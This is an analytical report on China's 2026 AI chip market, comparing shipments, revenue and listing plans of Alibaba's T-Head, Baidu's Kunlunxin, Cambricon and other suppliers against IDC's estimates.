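Alibaba and Baidu were the first customers for their own chips, and both still use them heavily. Baidu has gone further in selling to other companies. Banks estimate that outside customers provided about 40% of the 2025 revenue of its chip unit, Kunlunxin, according to 降噪NoNoise's *昆仑芯为何需要一场「带货式」IPO？* (2026), a column on the Chinese technology site DoNews. Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head, serves outside customers mainly through Alibaba's cloud, where they rent computing power.

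### From internal chip to product

Alibaba and Baidu have followed roughly the same route. Each designed a chip for its own workloads, ran its own services on it, rented it to cloud customers and then offered it for sale.

Baidu started making its own chips mainly to save money. It formed a team to work on AI computing in 2011. In an undated remark quoted in 伯虎财经's *AI时代，百度终于押对了？* (2026), its founder, Robin Li, said another company's chip cost $10,000 while Baidu could make one for 20,000 yuan (about $3,000). The Baidu figure probably leaves out the cost of designing the chip, which is much the same for 1,000 units as for 100,000. Baidu therefore has a reason to use as many as it can and then find other buyers.

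Alibaba was more worried about supply. In 2018, as the US tightened technology restrictions on China, Alibaba bought the Chinese processor designer C-Sky and merged it with an internal research team to form T-Head. Alibaba's chief technology officer at the time said the company needed resources and technology it could control, according to 华商韬略's *持续炸场！中国最独特的芯片公司，亮剑了* (2026). T-Head's first AI chip for data centers, the Hanguang 800 of 2019, handled only inference, while its Zhenwu chips also handle training.

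A company that runs its own services on its chip has large orders before any outsider trusts the product. Baidu showed its first Kunlun chip in 2018 and began deploying it widely in its own business in 2020. 降噪NoNoise argues that this let Kunlunxin skip some of the testing a new supplier faces in the open market, but it also led outsiders to ask whether the company could survive without Baidu.

Internal use also helps with software. Baidu's model team recently tuned one of its language models, ERNIE 5.5 Flash, to answer faster on Kunlunxin's P800. The best version generated text at about 6.2 times the original speed, according to *AI业务收入占比又过半* (2026), a sponsored article on Caixin's website. The team also tried changing how the chips exchange data, which made the model 14% slower. These are Baidu's own figures, and the sixfold gain partly reflects a slow starting point. Still, few outside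 customers have the engineers to do this themselves, and those who rent Baidu's models benefit from the team's work.

Renting chips through the cloud is an easier first step for outside customers than buying hardware, because the cloud company installs the cards, maintains the software and bears the risk that the chips perform poorly. Baidu calls this business "GPU cloud", and revenue from it was 191% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. The three largest customers by contract value all renewed in 2026 with multi-year contracts, one of which is six times as long as the contract it replaced. GPU cloud includes rented AI accelerators in general, so it is unclear how much of the revenue comes from Kunlunxin's chips.

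Selling the hardware itself is harder, partly because many customers have written their programs for Nvidia's software. In July 2026 T-Head published the source code of SAIL, the software that programs use to run on Zhenwu chips, and described it as compatible with the main AI tools (IT之家, *阿里平头哥真武 AI 芯片累计出货超 56 万片，开源 T-Head SAIL 软件栈*, 2026). Open code lets a customer's engineers adapt the software without waiting for T-Head.

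Amazon earlier did the same, designing chips to cut its cloud costs and then renting them to customers. It still mostly rents them out, while Kunlunxin already sells hardware directly. Amazon's chip business, which includes general-purpose processors, now has annualized revenue of more than $25 billion. Its chief executive has raised the possibility of selling whole racks to other companies, according to 虎嗅网.

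The last two steps can conflict when chips are scarce, since Baidu's cloud cannot rent out a card that Kunlunxin has sold to a bank. In August, Baidu executives told analysts that supply might remain constrained in the short term, according to the financial news outlet Yicai. Selling a card brings in money at once, while renting it out can bring in money for years. It is unclear how Baidu decides which cards to sell and which to rent out.

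### How in-house chips enter IDC's count

The press accounts don't say whether IDC counts chips that Alibaba and Baidu keep for their own use, but it almost certainly does. IDC's figures for T-Head add up to 398,000 units from January 2025 to June 2026, while Alibaba said in May that just over 560,000 Zhenwu chips had shipped in total. If IDC counted only chips sold directly to outsiders, about two-thirds of all Zhenwu chips would have been sold that way. That is hard to reconcile with 降噪NoNoise, which says T-Head reaches outsiders mainly through Alibaba's cloud.

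Prices also suggest that IDC's count of 116,000 Kunlunxin cards in 2025 was not limited to cards for outside customers. If it had covered only those cards, and outsiders accounted for 40% of the total, Kunlunxin would have shipped about 290,000 cards. The banks' revenue estimate of 3.5 billion yuan would then be only about 12,000 yuan per card, well below the 20,000 yuan that Li said a chip cost Baidu to make. The gap is wide, although Li's figure may refer to an older chip and Baidu may pay less than other customers.

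If IDC includes internal units, its figures for T-Head and Kunlunxin count every chip the two companies shipped, whoever the customer was, so they are a poor guide to how many sales the companies won against competitors. Alibaba's cloud can also gain outside customers without new shipments by renting out chips it previously used for its own services. A chip counts as one shipment no matter how many customers rent it in turn.

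### T-Head's chips

T-Head had two main accelerators in 2026, the older Zhenwu 810E and the new M890, and has announced the V900 for 2027.

| | Zhenwu 810E | Zhenwu M890 | Zhenwu V900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | second quarter of 2024 | May 2026 | first quarter of 2027 (planned) |
| Memory | 96 GB | 144 GB | 216 GB |
| Data rate between chips | 700 GB per second | 800 GB per second | 1,200 GB per second |
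| Performance, according to T-Head | | 3 times the 810E | 3 times the M890 |

A product table in Digital Citizen's *Alibaba unveils Zhenwu M890 AI chip with 144GB HBM3* gives the date for the 810E. T-Head did not publish the chip's specifications until January 2026, when Chen (2026), in *T-Head Unveils Specs of Its AI Chip*, linked the release to rumors of a stock listing. The delay fits a chip built for in-house use, since a company that is its own main customer has little need to publish a data sheet.

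Memory and the links between chips matter because a large language model does not fit on one accelerator and has to be spread over many, which constantly exchange results. T-Head's own switching chip lets 64 M890s communicate at full speed, and Alibaba sells a server that holds 128 M890s, according to Yicai's *Alibaba's T-Head Launches AI Chip With Triple the Computing Performance*. Chinese companies call such a machine a supernode, meaning a group of accelerators linked closely enough to work as one.

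In *Alibaba's T-Head builds China's Nvidia alternative*, Peddie (2026) gives the M890's peak speed as 0.6 petaflops, or 600 trillion calculations per second, on 16-bit numbers. Peddie also writes that 560,000 units of the chip have already shipped, but that is Alibaba's total for the whole Zhenwu series. Reuters (2026) reported the M890's launch on May 20, so the chip can account for only a small part of that total.

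赵 (2026), in *平头哥发布新一代AI芯片真武V900，明春上市*, reports that more than 1,000 V900s will be able to work together at full speed, and that a single cluster can grow to 500,000 cards. T-Head would need almost two years to make that many at its pace in the first half of 2026, so the figure is more likely a design limit than a plan. The V900 also handles 8-bit and 4-bit numbers directly. Calculations on shorter numbers are faster but less precise. The announcement does not specify which number format the comparison uses, so some of the threefold gain could come from using shorter numbers.

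In May, T-Head planned to release the V900 in the third quarter of 2027, but by September it was promising mass production and sales in the first quarter of that year. Another chip, the J900, is due in the third quarter of 2028.

### T-Head's customers and revenue

In May 2026, Alibaba counted more than 400 corporate customers in 20 industries for its Zhenwu chips, according to Quartz (2026). By early August, it counted more than 650, including companies in autonomous driving, finance, energy and manufacturing.

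虎嗅网 attributes all 650 customers to the M890, which is probably a mistake. On an August 20 call with analysts, Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, gave the figure for Zhenwu chips in general. On the same call, as Yicai reported, Wu said supernodes with the M890 had only recently gone on sale at scale in Alibaba's cloud. The chip could hardly have had 650 customers by then.

The number of customers grew by about 60% in less than three months. Customer growth is a poor measure of shipments, because a startup that rents eight chips for a week may count the same as a carmaker that rents thousands for a year.

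Revenue is a slightly better guide. In March Wu put T-Head's annualized revenue on the order of 10 billion yuan, or about $1.5 billion, according to 虎嗅网. If T-Head ships 266,000 accelerators a year, twice its figure for the first half of 2026, that is roughly 38,000 yuan ($5,600) per accelerator. If revenue is close to 10 billion yuan, the average for accelerators alone is lower, because T-Head also sells server processors, storage controllers and network chips. But Wu's wording could also mean a considerably larger sum.

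T-Head's revenue has since become harder to follow. In August Alibaba began reporting its cloud business and T-Head as one segment, with revenue of 48.4 billion yuan in the quarter to June, up 45% from a year earlier. At the rate Wu gave in March, T-Head's revenue would equal only about 5% of that. Some of T-Head's revenue presumably came from sales to the cloud business, and a segment's reported revenue normally excludes sales between its own parts.

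### Alibaba's total and IDC's

Alibaba's total of 560,000 chips runs from the start of the Zhenwu series to May 20, 2026, while IDC's 133,000 covers only January to June 2026. The two figures can still be compared by working out how many chips T-Head must have shipped before 2025 for both to be right.

IDC counted 265,000 T-Head units in 2025. If T-Head shipped its 133,000 units for the first half of 2026 at a steady pace, about 103,000 of them had shipped by May 20. That leaves about 192,000 of the 560,000 total for the years before 2025. Even if all 133,000 had shipped by May 20, the earlier years must account for at least 162,000.

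This is a lot for a new product. If the 810E came out in the second quarter of 2024, T-Head had at most nine months to ship those chips before 2025. That is 18,000 to 21,000 a month, compared with 22,000 a month in 2025. T-Head would have had to reach nearly full volume at launch, while most chips take several quarters to reach it.

The gap has several possible explanations. Alibaba may include earlier chips in the Zhenwu total, or it may count single chips while IDC counts cards, which sometimes carry two. IDC may also miss some chips that go straight into Alibaba's data centers, because outsiders can observe little there.

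If IDC undercounted T-Head's shipments, it could have missed a substantial number. In the extreme case, T-Head shipped all 560,000 chips between January 2025 and May 20, 2026. At a steady pace, that would be about 200,000 in the first half of 2026, or almost 10% of the market instead of 7%. The actual share is probably between those figures, since T-Head must have shipped some chips in 2024. T-Head would remain the third-largest supplier either way.

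Alibaba's total does not show whether shipments rose during 2026. IT之家 still reported it as "over 560,000" on July 18, two months after the M890 launched. At IDC's rate, T-Head would have shipped another 43,000 chips by then, so the company was probably repeating its May figure.

### Why T-Head's share stayed level

T-Head gained no share, unlike its closest competitors, most likely because it was between products. The M890 appeared near the end of the half, and its supernodes went on sale at scale only around August. So most of the 133,000 units must have been 810Es, a design already about two years old.

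The timing supports this explanation, but there is no direct evidence that buyers held back, and Kunlunxin gained share with older products even though its customers also had a reason to wait. Baidu had announced Kunlunxin's next chip, the M100, in November 2025.

Wu expects M890 sales to keep growing through the second half, and said in September that T-Head's annual shipments would rise sharply. If the change of product was the main cause, IDC's figure for the second half should be well above 133,000. But Alibaba may need fewer chips, because each M890 should do the work of about three 810Es. Demand for computing would have to grow fast for the number of chips shipped to rise much.

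Limited factory capacity affects every Chinese designer, so it may also have kept T-Head from growing. But smaller competitors grew despite the shortage, so T-Head would need to have received a smaller share of the available capacity than before. The estimates in 虎嗅网 don't show whether it did, because they give shares only for Huawei and Cambricon.

The timing of orders is the weakest of the three explanations. T-Head sells mainly through Alibaba, so a pause in Alibaba's data-center construction could keep T-Head's shipments flat for half a year, but no published figure shows such a pause. Alibaba has also been buying from Huawei. Alibaba and Tencent together reserved more than 450,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950PR chips, according to 虎嗅网, which does not say when Huawei will deliver them. If many arrived in the first half, they may have replaced Zhenwu chips.

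An error in IDC's estimate could also hide growth in T-Head's share, but only if the error changed between the two periods. If IDC missed a quarter of T-Head's chips in both 2025 and 2026, T-Head's share would be higher than reported but just as flat.

### Kunlunxin's chips and customers

Kunlunxin's main product in 2026 was the P800. Baidu expects its successor, the M100, a chip for large-scale inference, to be ready for mass production by the end of the year, according to 东方财富网's *百度第三季度GPU云收入增长191%，昆仑芯M100预计年底前具备量产条件* (2026). Kunlunxin's shipments in the first half were therefore essentially all P800s and older chips.

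Baidu announced the M100 and a later chip, the M300, as part of a plan that runs to 2030. The plan also includes a series of supernodes called Tianchi. In November 2026, Baidu presented a 1,024-card version, which it intends to put into commercial use in 2027.

It is not yet possible to say exactly how much of Kunlunxin's output Baidu buys. A listing prospectus would normally show this, but Kunlunxin filed its Hong Kong application confidentially, so the best available figures are the banks' estimates in 降噪NoNoise:

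| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | about 2 billion yuan | 3.5 billion yuan | 6.6 billion yuan |
| Profit or loss | loss of about 200 million yuan | about break-even | no estimate given |
| Share from outside customers | no estimate given | about 40% | no estimate given |

Earlier headlines on DoNews, from December 2025, put Kunlunxin's revenue lower, at "over" 1 billion yuan in 2024 and "over" 2 billion in 2025. Both could be true alongside the banks' figures, but they suggest that estimates of its revenue vary by a factor of almost two.

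According to the banks' figures, outside customers paid Kunlunxin about 1.4 billion yuan in 2025 and Baidu paid 2.1 billion. If both paid the same price per card, outside customers bought about 46,000 of the 116,000 cards and Baidu bought about 70,000. If the split was the same in the first half of 2026, outside customers received 28,000 to 36,000 cards, or less than 2% of the Chinese market. The actual number may be higher, since Kunlunxin has been working hard to find new customers.

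The 2026 revenue estimate of 6.6 billion yuan implies a strong second half. At the 2025 average of about 30,000 yuan per card, it would require about 219,000 cards. The first half accounted for 70,000 to 90,000, which leaves about 130,000 to 150,000 for the second. Higher prices or sales of complete systems could reduce that number, but the M100 will probably come too late to contribute much.

Baidu's accounts give only a broad view of its chip business. Its revenue from AI cloud infrastructure was 8.2 billion yuan in the third quarter of 2026, up 94% from a year earlier. Kunlunxin, GPU cloud and paid access to AI models together made up more than half of that revenue, according to 东方财富网's *百度Q3电话会：AI云基础设施的投资回收周期正在缩短* (2026). Baidu named GPU cloud as the main source of growth, so the rise in revenue doesn't show that chip sales rose as much.

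Kunlunxin's known outside customers include China Merchants Bank, the utility China Southern Power Grid, the carmaker Geely and the phone maker Vivo. Unnamed sources cited in *消息称百度旗下昆仑芯瞄准 500 亿美元估值，计划赴港 IPO* (杨, 2026) said that Tencent had also become a customer and that ByteDance was considering the chips. Tencent would be a notable buyer because it competes with Baidu in cloud services and has its own chip.

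### The China Mobile tender and the large clusters

Kunlunxin's best-known success outside Baidu is in a tender by China Mobile, the state-owned phone company, for about 1 billion yuan of inference equipment. Kunlunxin took 70% of two lots and all of a third, according to 虎嗅网, but the article does not give the size of each lot.

At 30,000 yuan per card, the 1 billion yuan order would cover roughly 33,000 cards, or fewer if the price included complete servers. That is at most 29% of Kunlunxin's shipments in 2025. The order is a much larger share of its outside business, equal to about 70% of what the banks think outside customers paid that year.

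DoNews mentioned the order on January 2, 2026, so China Mobile awarded it before the period that IDC's latest figures cover. Some of the cards may have shipped in 2025 and some in 2026. If most shipped in 2025, Kunlunxin needed other large orders to keep its outside sales steady.

Large clusters also make Kunlunxin's shipments uneven. Baidu has switched on a cluster of 30,000 P800s, about a quarter of Kunlunxin's shipments in 2025. Baidu told analysts in August that Kunlunxin had delivered several clusters on the scale of 10,000 cards since the start of 2025, to customers in internet, finance, energy and manufacturing.

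A 10,000-card cluster accounts for about half a percentage point of the market in a half-year. Kunlunxin's gain of about one point since 2025 therefore equals roughly two such clusters, and a shipping delay of a few weeks around the end of June could have erased much of it. The clusters are still better evidence of demand than a list of customer names, because customers don't buy 10,000 cards just to test them.

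### Two plans for separate companies

Baidu has taken formal steps to list Kunlunxin, while Alibaba has only left the option open for T-Head.

Kunlunxin became a separate company with outside investors in 2021. It applied to list in Hong Kong on January 1, 2026, after the exchange cleared Baidu's plan to spin it off, according to Baidu's filing with the exchange, *Proposed Spin-off and Separate Listing of Kunlunxin on the Main Board* (2026). In May, it also registered for the investment-bank coaching that companies must complete before applying to Shanghai's STAR Market, an exchange for technology companies. At that point, Baidu owned 57.67% of Kunlunxin, which it expects to keep as a subsidiary.

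Baidu's (2026) stated reasons for the spin-off include showing Kunlunxin's value separately and widening its access to finance. The spin-off could also help sales, because Tencent or ByteDance may be more willing to depend on a supplier with its own shareholders and published accounts than on a competitor's department.

Investors valued Kunlunxin at about 21 billion yuan ($3 billion) in July 2025. In June 2026 the American news site The Information reported that the company was targeting a valuation of $50 billion, according to The Straits Times' *Baidu's AI chip unit Kunlunxin targets $64.6 billion Hong Kong IPO* (2026), whose headline gives the figure in Singapore dollars. Only weeks earlier, DoNews had mentioned a possible valuation of HK$50 billion (about $6.4 billion).

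A value of $50 billion would be about 50 times the banks' estimate of Kunlunxin's 2026 revenue. It would also be about twice the value of Baidu, which had fallen to HK$190 billion ($24 billion) by November 17, according to 快马财媒's *AI收入首超53%股价却创出新低，百度还在替算力打工* (2026). Baidu's stake in Kunlunxin would be worth nearly $29 billion.

That comparison does not prove that the target is unrealistic, because investors evidently apply a steep discount to everything Baidu owns. Baidu also held 276.6 billion yuan (about $41 billion) in cash and investments, which was more than the stock market value of the whole company. Still, that market value did not reflect a chip business worth $50 billion.

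The Information also reported that Kunlunxin asked potential investors, as a condition of getting shares, to buy chips worth three to seven times as much as the shares. An investor who put in $100 million would have to order $300 million to $700 million of chips. For comparison, the banks put Kunlunxin's entire revenue for 2025 at about $520 million. An experienced chip investor told 降噪NoNoise that the condition was not binding and set no deadline or fixed amount.

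If investors do place such orders, Kunlunxin's outside sales will become harder to interpret, because IDC's count would not separate buyers who wanted the chips from those who accepted them to get shares.

Baidu warned in January that the listing needed further approvals and might not happen. In August it said the listing was still in progress, and the reports on its November results mention no date.

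T-Head is not known to have applied for a listing. Rumors of one circulated in January, and in May Quartz cited a Bloomberg report that Alibaba planned one. According to 虎嗅网, Caixin's sources said Alibaba had decided to support a future listing. Wu has said only that a listing is possible, and Alibaba has given no timetable.

虎嗅网 interprets Alibaba's decision to report T-Head together with its cloud business as preparation for the stock market, with chips and cloud combined into one attractive business. But combined reporting also hides the figures investors would need to value T-Head alone, and it makes sense because T-Head's chips mostly reach customers through Alibaba's cloud. Kunlunxin will have to publish its sales to Baidu if its listing goes ahead, while Alibaba can keep the equivalent figure for T-Head private.

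## How did Cambricon move ahead of Kunlunxin?

Cambricon probably moved ahead because internet companies placed large orders and it had bought enough components to fill them. IDC counted 116,000 accelerators each for Cambricon and Kunlunxin in 2025. Cambricon's lead in the first half of 2026 was at most 30,000, and a single big customer could account for all of it.

### An independent chip designer

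Cambricon, founded in Beijing in 2016, has no parent company and no cloud business. Its founder, Chen Tianshi, a former researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, still runs it and owns 28%. In its early years it licensed processor designs that went into more than 100 million phones and other devices. That business has almost disappeared. In 2025, licensing and software brought in 2.3 million yuan of the company's 6.5 billion yuan in revenue, according to its annual report, *2025年年度报告* (2026).

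Cambricon designs chips and pays other firms to manufacture, package and test them. Customers can buy the chips on cards or in complete servers. For customers with less technical skill, it also assembles whole clusters, using partners' servers, storage and network equipment. It makes 99% of its sales without distributors.

Cambricon's accelerators belong to IDC's non-GPU class and handle both training and inference. The company designed its own instruction set, the basic commands a processor can carry out, around the calculations that AI models use most. It claims a significant advantage over GPUs in speed and power consumption on these calculations, but its annual report contains no measurements to support this claim.

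The report is also vague about which chips the company now sells. Its list of data-center chips ends with the Siyuan 370 and includes the older Siyuan 290, which won an award in 2021. Cambricon says it left out information that could harm its business, possibly including details of newer products.

Cambricon is developing a new processor architecture and instruction set but has not published a date for them. It plans to make separate chips for training, for inference with language models, and for inference with models that also handle images or video, as well as a switching chip to connect them. In October 2025 it sold new shares for 3.985 billion yuan, mainly to pay for these chips and their software.

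### Moving a model onto Cambricon's chips

Developers usually write AI models in a framework such as PyTorch or TensorFlow, a software package that provides the standard building blocks. Cambricon's software connects these frameworks to its chips, so customers can keep most of their code. For example, when a model multiplies two large tables of numbers, the framework calls a routine from Cambricon's math library instead of Nvidia's.

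The difficult part is handling operations that the library lacks or runs slowly. An engineer can write routines for these in BANG, Cambricon's own programming language, and a compiler translates them into instructions for the chip. Models that run on many chips also need Cambricon's communication software, which moves data between the chips. The customer then has to check that the model still gives accurate results and tune it for speed.

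Cambricon does much of this work in advance for popular Chinese models. In the first half of 2026 it announced inference support for the GLM, DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and MiniMax families. For training, it was still adapting and optimizing its software for DeepSeek, Qwen and Tencent's Hunyuan, according to National Business Daily's *寒武纪交出半年报* (2026). It had DeepSeek-V3.2 running on the model's release day, which the industry calls "Day 0" support.

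This saves customers time, but "support" means only that a model runs. The company's announcements don't include speeds or costs, so they don't show whether a model runs better on Cambricon's chips than on Kunlunxin's. They also don't show that the models' developers buy Cambricon's chips, because the models are open and anyone can adapt them.

### Sales and profit

Cambricon's revenue in the first half of 2026 rose 108% from a year earlier to 5.996 billion yuan ($892 million), and its net profit rose 123% to 2.311 billion yuan. According to TrendForce's *China's AI Chip Makers Make Waves* (2026), almost all of the revenue, 5.994 billion yuan, came from data-center products, which the company calls its cloud line.

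Quarterly figures from the company's filings show when the growth happened:

| Quarter | Revenue (billion yuan) | Net profit (billion yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| January to March 2025 | 1.11 | 0.36 |
| April to June 2025 | 1.77 | 0.68 |
| July to September 2025 | 1.73 | 0.57 |
| October to December 2025 | 1.89 | 0.45 |
| January to March 2026 | 2.88 | 1.01 |
| April to June 2026 | 3.11 | 1.30 |
| July to September 2026 | 3.53 | 1.40 |

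Revenue hardly grew between the second and fourth quarters of 2025, then jumped 53% at the start of 2026. If shipments followed the same pattern, they rose sharply at the turn of the year and then grew more slowly, so they were almost equal in the first two quarters of 2026.

Cambricon's revenue and profit both reached record highs in the third quarter of 2026. Revenue grew by 13.5% from the previous quarter, compared with 7.8% in the second quarter, as 郑 (2026) reports in *寒武纪前三季度营收净利润双双翻倍，营收95亿元、存货116亿元*. Only profit growth slowed, although 中国证券报's *国产AI芯片龙头，业绩同比增长147%，存货超百亿元* (2026) describes quarter-on-quarter growth as slowing.

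Cambricon's research spending rose 30% to 702 million yuan in the first half, but fell to 11.7% of revenue from 18.8% a year earlier. Spending then rose sharply to 523 million yuan in the third quarter. The research staff grew from 792 to 1,007 in the year to June.

### Do the sales match IDC's count?

IDC's figures can rarely be checked against a company's own, but Cambricon's annual report lists sales of 117,436 chips and cards in 2025, about 1% more than IDC's 116,000. Cambricon's total also covers products for small computers outside data centers, which could explain the difference. The close match may not be independent confirmation of IDC's figure, because Cambricon published its number in March 2026, a month before IDC's figures appeared in the press, and IDC may have used it.

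Revenue is the only figure available to compare with IDC's estimate for the first half of 2026. Cambricon's revenue from data-center products was 85% higher than in an average half-year of 2025. IDC's estimate that Cambricon shipped 90,000 to 100,000 accelerators implies an increase of 55% to 72% over the same baseline. Both can be right if revenue per accelerator rose by 7% to 19%, from about 55,800 yuan in 2025 to between 60,000 and 67,000 yuan.

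An increase of that size is plausible. Cambricon may have shifted its sales toward expensive cards or complete servers, which bring in more revenue per accelerator. It may also have raised prices to cover rising material costs.

Cambricon's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of its products, was 55.15% in 2025 and 55.25% in the first half of 2026, according to 中财网's *寒武纪半年报净利暴增122% AI算力弹性加速释放* (2026). The margin would have widened if Cambricon had only raised the price of the same cards while their cost stayed the same. So if revenue per accelerator did rise, the cost of each one rose at about the same rate, which fits either costlier products or costlier materials.

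Prices may also have stayed the same. At the 2025 average price, Cambricon's revenue would correspond to about 107,000 accelerators, or 5.3% of the market. That rounds to the 5% that Reuters reported, although it is above the upper limit of 100,000 in Southern Metropolis Daily's account. Cambricon's revenue therefore gives no strong reason to doubt IDC's estimate.

### Who buys the chips

Cambricon's five largest customers provided 88.66% of its revenue in 2025. The annual report doesn't name them but does show how much most of them spent:

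| Customer in 2025 | Purchases (billion yuan) | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Largest | 1.70 | 26% |
| Second | 1.40 | 22% |
| Third | about 1.24 | 19% |
| Fourth | 0.76 | 12% |
| Fifth | 0.65 | 10% |

The third customer's figure is the total for all five customers minus the figures for the other four. Based on the average revenue per accelerator, the largest customer bought about 30,000 units, which is also the most by which Cambricon could have led Kunlunxin in the first half of 2026.

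The third customer was a long-term partner, and the other four were new in 2025. Cambricon can evidently win big buyers quickly, perhaps because it does not compete with them in cloud services as Baidu does. But at most one of its five largest customers from 2024 was still in the top five a year later.

Cambricon describes its customers only by industry. It credited its growth in the first half of 2026 mainly to finance and internet companies. According to 卜 (2026), in *寒武纪上半年营收、净利双双翻倍*, its internet customers use the chips for large models and for search and recommendations, and some have begun to train models on them at scale. Cambricon also won a retail customer that uses AI to count shoppers and prevent theft, but such orders are still small.

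TrendForce cites a press report that ByteDance is Cambricon's largest customer and has ordered 200,000 chips in advance. At its first-half pace, Cambricon would need at least a year to produce that many, and the order would be worth at least 12 billion yuan at the prices implied by IDC's count. The report gives no delivery dates. ByteDance is a plausible buyer, since TrendForce also found that China's largest internet companies were rapidly adding chips from Huawei and Cambricon (Deng, 2026, *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market*).

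A summary on the website of Caixin Global (2026) lists the AI developers DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, the company behind Kimi, as customers. The evidence for these two is weaker because the summary is marked as AI-generated and could be listing companies whose models run on the chips rather than companies that buy them.

### What the stockpile says about future shipments

Cambricon has been buying components much faster than it uses them. Its inventories were 11.66 billion yuan at the end of September 2026, more than its revenue for the first nine months of the year, according to its *2026年第三季度报告* (2026).

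| | End of 2025 | End of June 2026 | End of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventories (billion yuan) | 4.94 | 8.25 | 11.66 |
| Advance payments to suppliers (billion yuan) | 0.74 | 2.91 | 3.04 |
| Advance payments from customers (billion yuan) | less than 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.14 |

The products Cambricon sold in the first half cost it about 2.7 billion yuan, so the June inventories would cover roughly 18 months of sales at the same rate. The inventories cost as much as 280,000 to 310,000 finished accelerators. 中财网 attributes the increase mainly to raw materials and goods still at outside manufacturers, which Cambricon can't ship straight away.

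The annual report also lists 857,057 unsold chips and cards at the end of 2025, about seven times that year's sales. Most are probably cheap chips for smaller devices. Few can be data-center accelerators, because at the average cost of about 25,000 yuan each, the unsold units would have been worth more than 21 billion yuan, over four times the company's total inventory.

Cambricon's advance payments to suppliers, for components or manufacturing capacity it had yet to receive, nearly quadrupled in the first half. In the third quarter they grew by only 4% while inventories rose by 41%, so some of what Cambricon had paid for earlier had probably arrived. The company also bought a lot on credit, and its unpaid bills to suppliers rose from 0.35 billion yuan at the end of 2025 to 4.97 billion in September.

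All this shows that Cambricon expects to ship far more, but doesn't prove that it can. Inventories also grow when a manufacturer has most of a product's parts and is waiting for the last one. In August, Caixin reported that Morgan Stanley had cut its target price for Cambricon's shares after the bank's supply-chain research found deliveries below expectations. The bank suggested that slow growth in manufacturing capacity and a memory shortage might be responsible.

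Customers' advance payments are weak evidence of demand. Cambricon held 0.19 billion yuan of them in June, enough to buy only about 3,000 accelerators, or less than 2% of the order attributed to ByteDance. The order could still be real, because large buyers can often pay on or after delivery. But Cambricon is financing most of the stockpile with its own money or suppliers' credit, so it would bear much of the loss if customers changed their minds.

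Cambricon's sales target helps explain the size of its stockpile. After its third-quarter results, the company repeated its target of at least 100 billion yuan in combined revenue for 2026 through 2028. 郑 describes this as a performance-assessment target, so it is probably part of the share plan Cambricon proposed in July, which would initially cover 945 employees, or 85% of the workforce.

Cambricon is far below that pace. If the fourth quarter matches the third, revenue for 2026 will be about 13 billion yuan, leaving 87 billion for the next two years. At 60,000 to 67,000 yuan per accelerator, Cambricon would have to sell 650,000 to 725,000 units a year, not far below the 812,000 that Huawei shipped in 2025.

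Even optimistic analysts expected revenue to start below the target's average of 33 billion yuan a year. In February, 张, 林 and 王 (2026), of the broker Huatai, forecast revenue of 16.9 billion yuan in 2026 and 40.8 billion in 2027. To meet that 2026 forecast, Cambricon would need fourth-quarter revenue of 7.3 billion yuan, about twice its quarterly record.

### The risks Cambricon names

Cambricon warns in its annual report that its results would suffer if its main customers ran into trouble or bought less. It is responding by improving its products and looking for customers in more industries. This has helped a little, as the five largest customers' share of revenue fell from 94.63% in 2024 to 88.66% in 2025. But revenue grew more than fivefold, so the company now depends on a few buyers for much larger sums.

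Supply is a harder problem. The US government has put Cambricon and some of its subsidiaries on the Entity List, a trade blacklist that restricts their access to American technology. The company warns that this threatens its supply chain and that changing suppliers would be costly. One unnamed supplier received 4.2 billion yuan in 2025, or 55% of Cambricon's purchases.

In response, Cambricon points out that it owns its core technology, and promises to stay in close contact with its partners and "actively explore" solutions. Nobody can withdraw a license for designs Cambricon owns, but the company still has no factory of its own. 卜 also notes that Cambricon has disclosed few specific measures.

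Cambricon has a clearer plan for rising material prices, which is to buy ahead and update its products. Buying ahead also protects it against supply interruptions, but increases another risk it lists, that inventories might lose value. The company says it buys according to orders and its forecasts of demand. If those forecasts are too high, or if its next chips need different parts, it could have to write off some of the stockpile.

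## Who makes up the rest of the market?

Hygon, Moore Threads, MetaX, Iluvatar CoreX, Enflame, Biren and AMD probably supplied most of the remaining accelerators. The press has reported IDC's unit figures only for Hygon and Moore Threads, and both are ranges. Dividing the other Chinese companies' revenue by an assumed price per card gives a rough estimate of their shipments. These estimates leave 100,000 to 255,000 units in IDC's total unaccounted for, and AMD probably shipped a good part of them.

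| Supplier | Main data-center products | Revenue, January to June 2026 | Growth from a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hygon | DCU accelerators, server processors | 9.1 billion yuan | 66.5% |
| Moore Threads | MTT S5000 | 1.736 billion yuan | 147% |
| MetaX | C500 and C600 | 1.324 billion yuan | 45% |
| Iluvatar CoreX | TG series for training, ZK series for inference | 0.946 billion yuan | 192% |
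| Enflame and Biren | CloudBlazer cards (Enflame), BR series (Biren) | about 2.4 billion yuan together | 259% to 289% for Enflame (company forecast) |

TMTPost put the combined half-year revenue of these six companies and Cambricon at about 21.46 billion yuan. The figure for Enflame and Biren is what remains after subtracting about 19.1 billion yuan for Cambricon and the first four companies in the table.

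### Hygon

Hygon shipped only 50,000 to 70,000 accelerators in the first half of 2026, but it had more revenue than Cambricon because it also sells general-purpose server processors. Caixin Global puts Hygon's revenue at 9.1 billion yuan and its net profit at 1.8 billion. These figures come from an AI-generated summary, but the summary's numbers for Cambricon and Moore Threads match what those companies reported.

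Hygon's revenue of 9.1 billion yuan covers both processors and AI accelerators. Kunlunxin's average revenue per card was about 30,000 yuan in 2025, and the upper estimate for Cambricon in 2026 is 67,000 yuan. At prices in that range, Hygon's accelerators would have brought in 1.5 billion to 4.7 billion yuan, or 16% to 52% of its revenue. Its 66.5% growth may therefore have come more from processors than from AI chips.

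Hygon calls its accelerators deep computing units, or DCUs. A DCU works much like a GPU, running thousands of parallel threads that carry out the same instruction on different data. The industry calls this type of chip a general-purpose GPU, or GPGPU, when customers use it for general calculation instead of images.

Compatibility with existing software helps Hygon sell both products in different ways. Its server processors use x86, the same instruction set as Intel's and AMD's. A bank that runs an old payment system on Intel servers can usually move it to Hygon servers without changing the program. If the new servers used a different instruction set, someone would have to produce and test a new version of every program, and the company that wrote the original may no longer exist.

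For accelerators, compatibility is mostly about source code. Many AI programs depend on CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, either directly or through a framework such as PyTorch. If a chipmaker's software has equivalents of CUDA's functions, engineers can recompile a program and fix the parts that fail, which is much less work than rewriting it.

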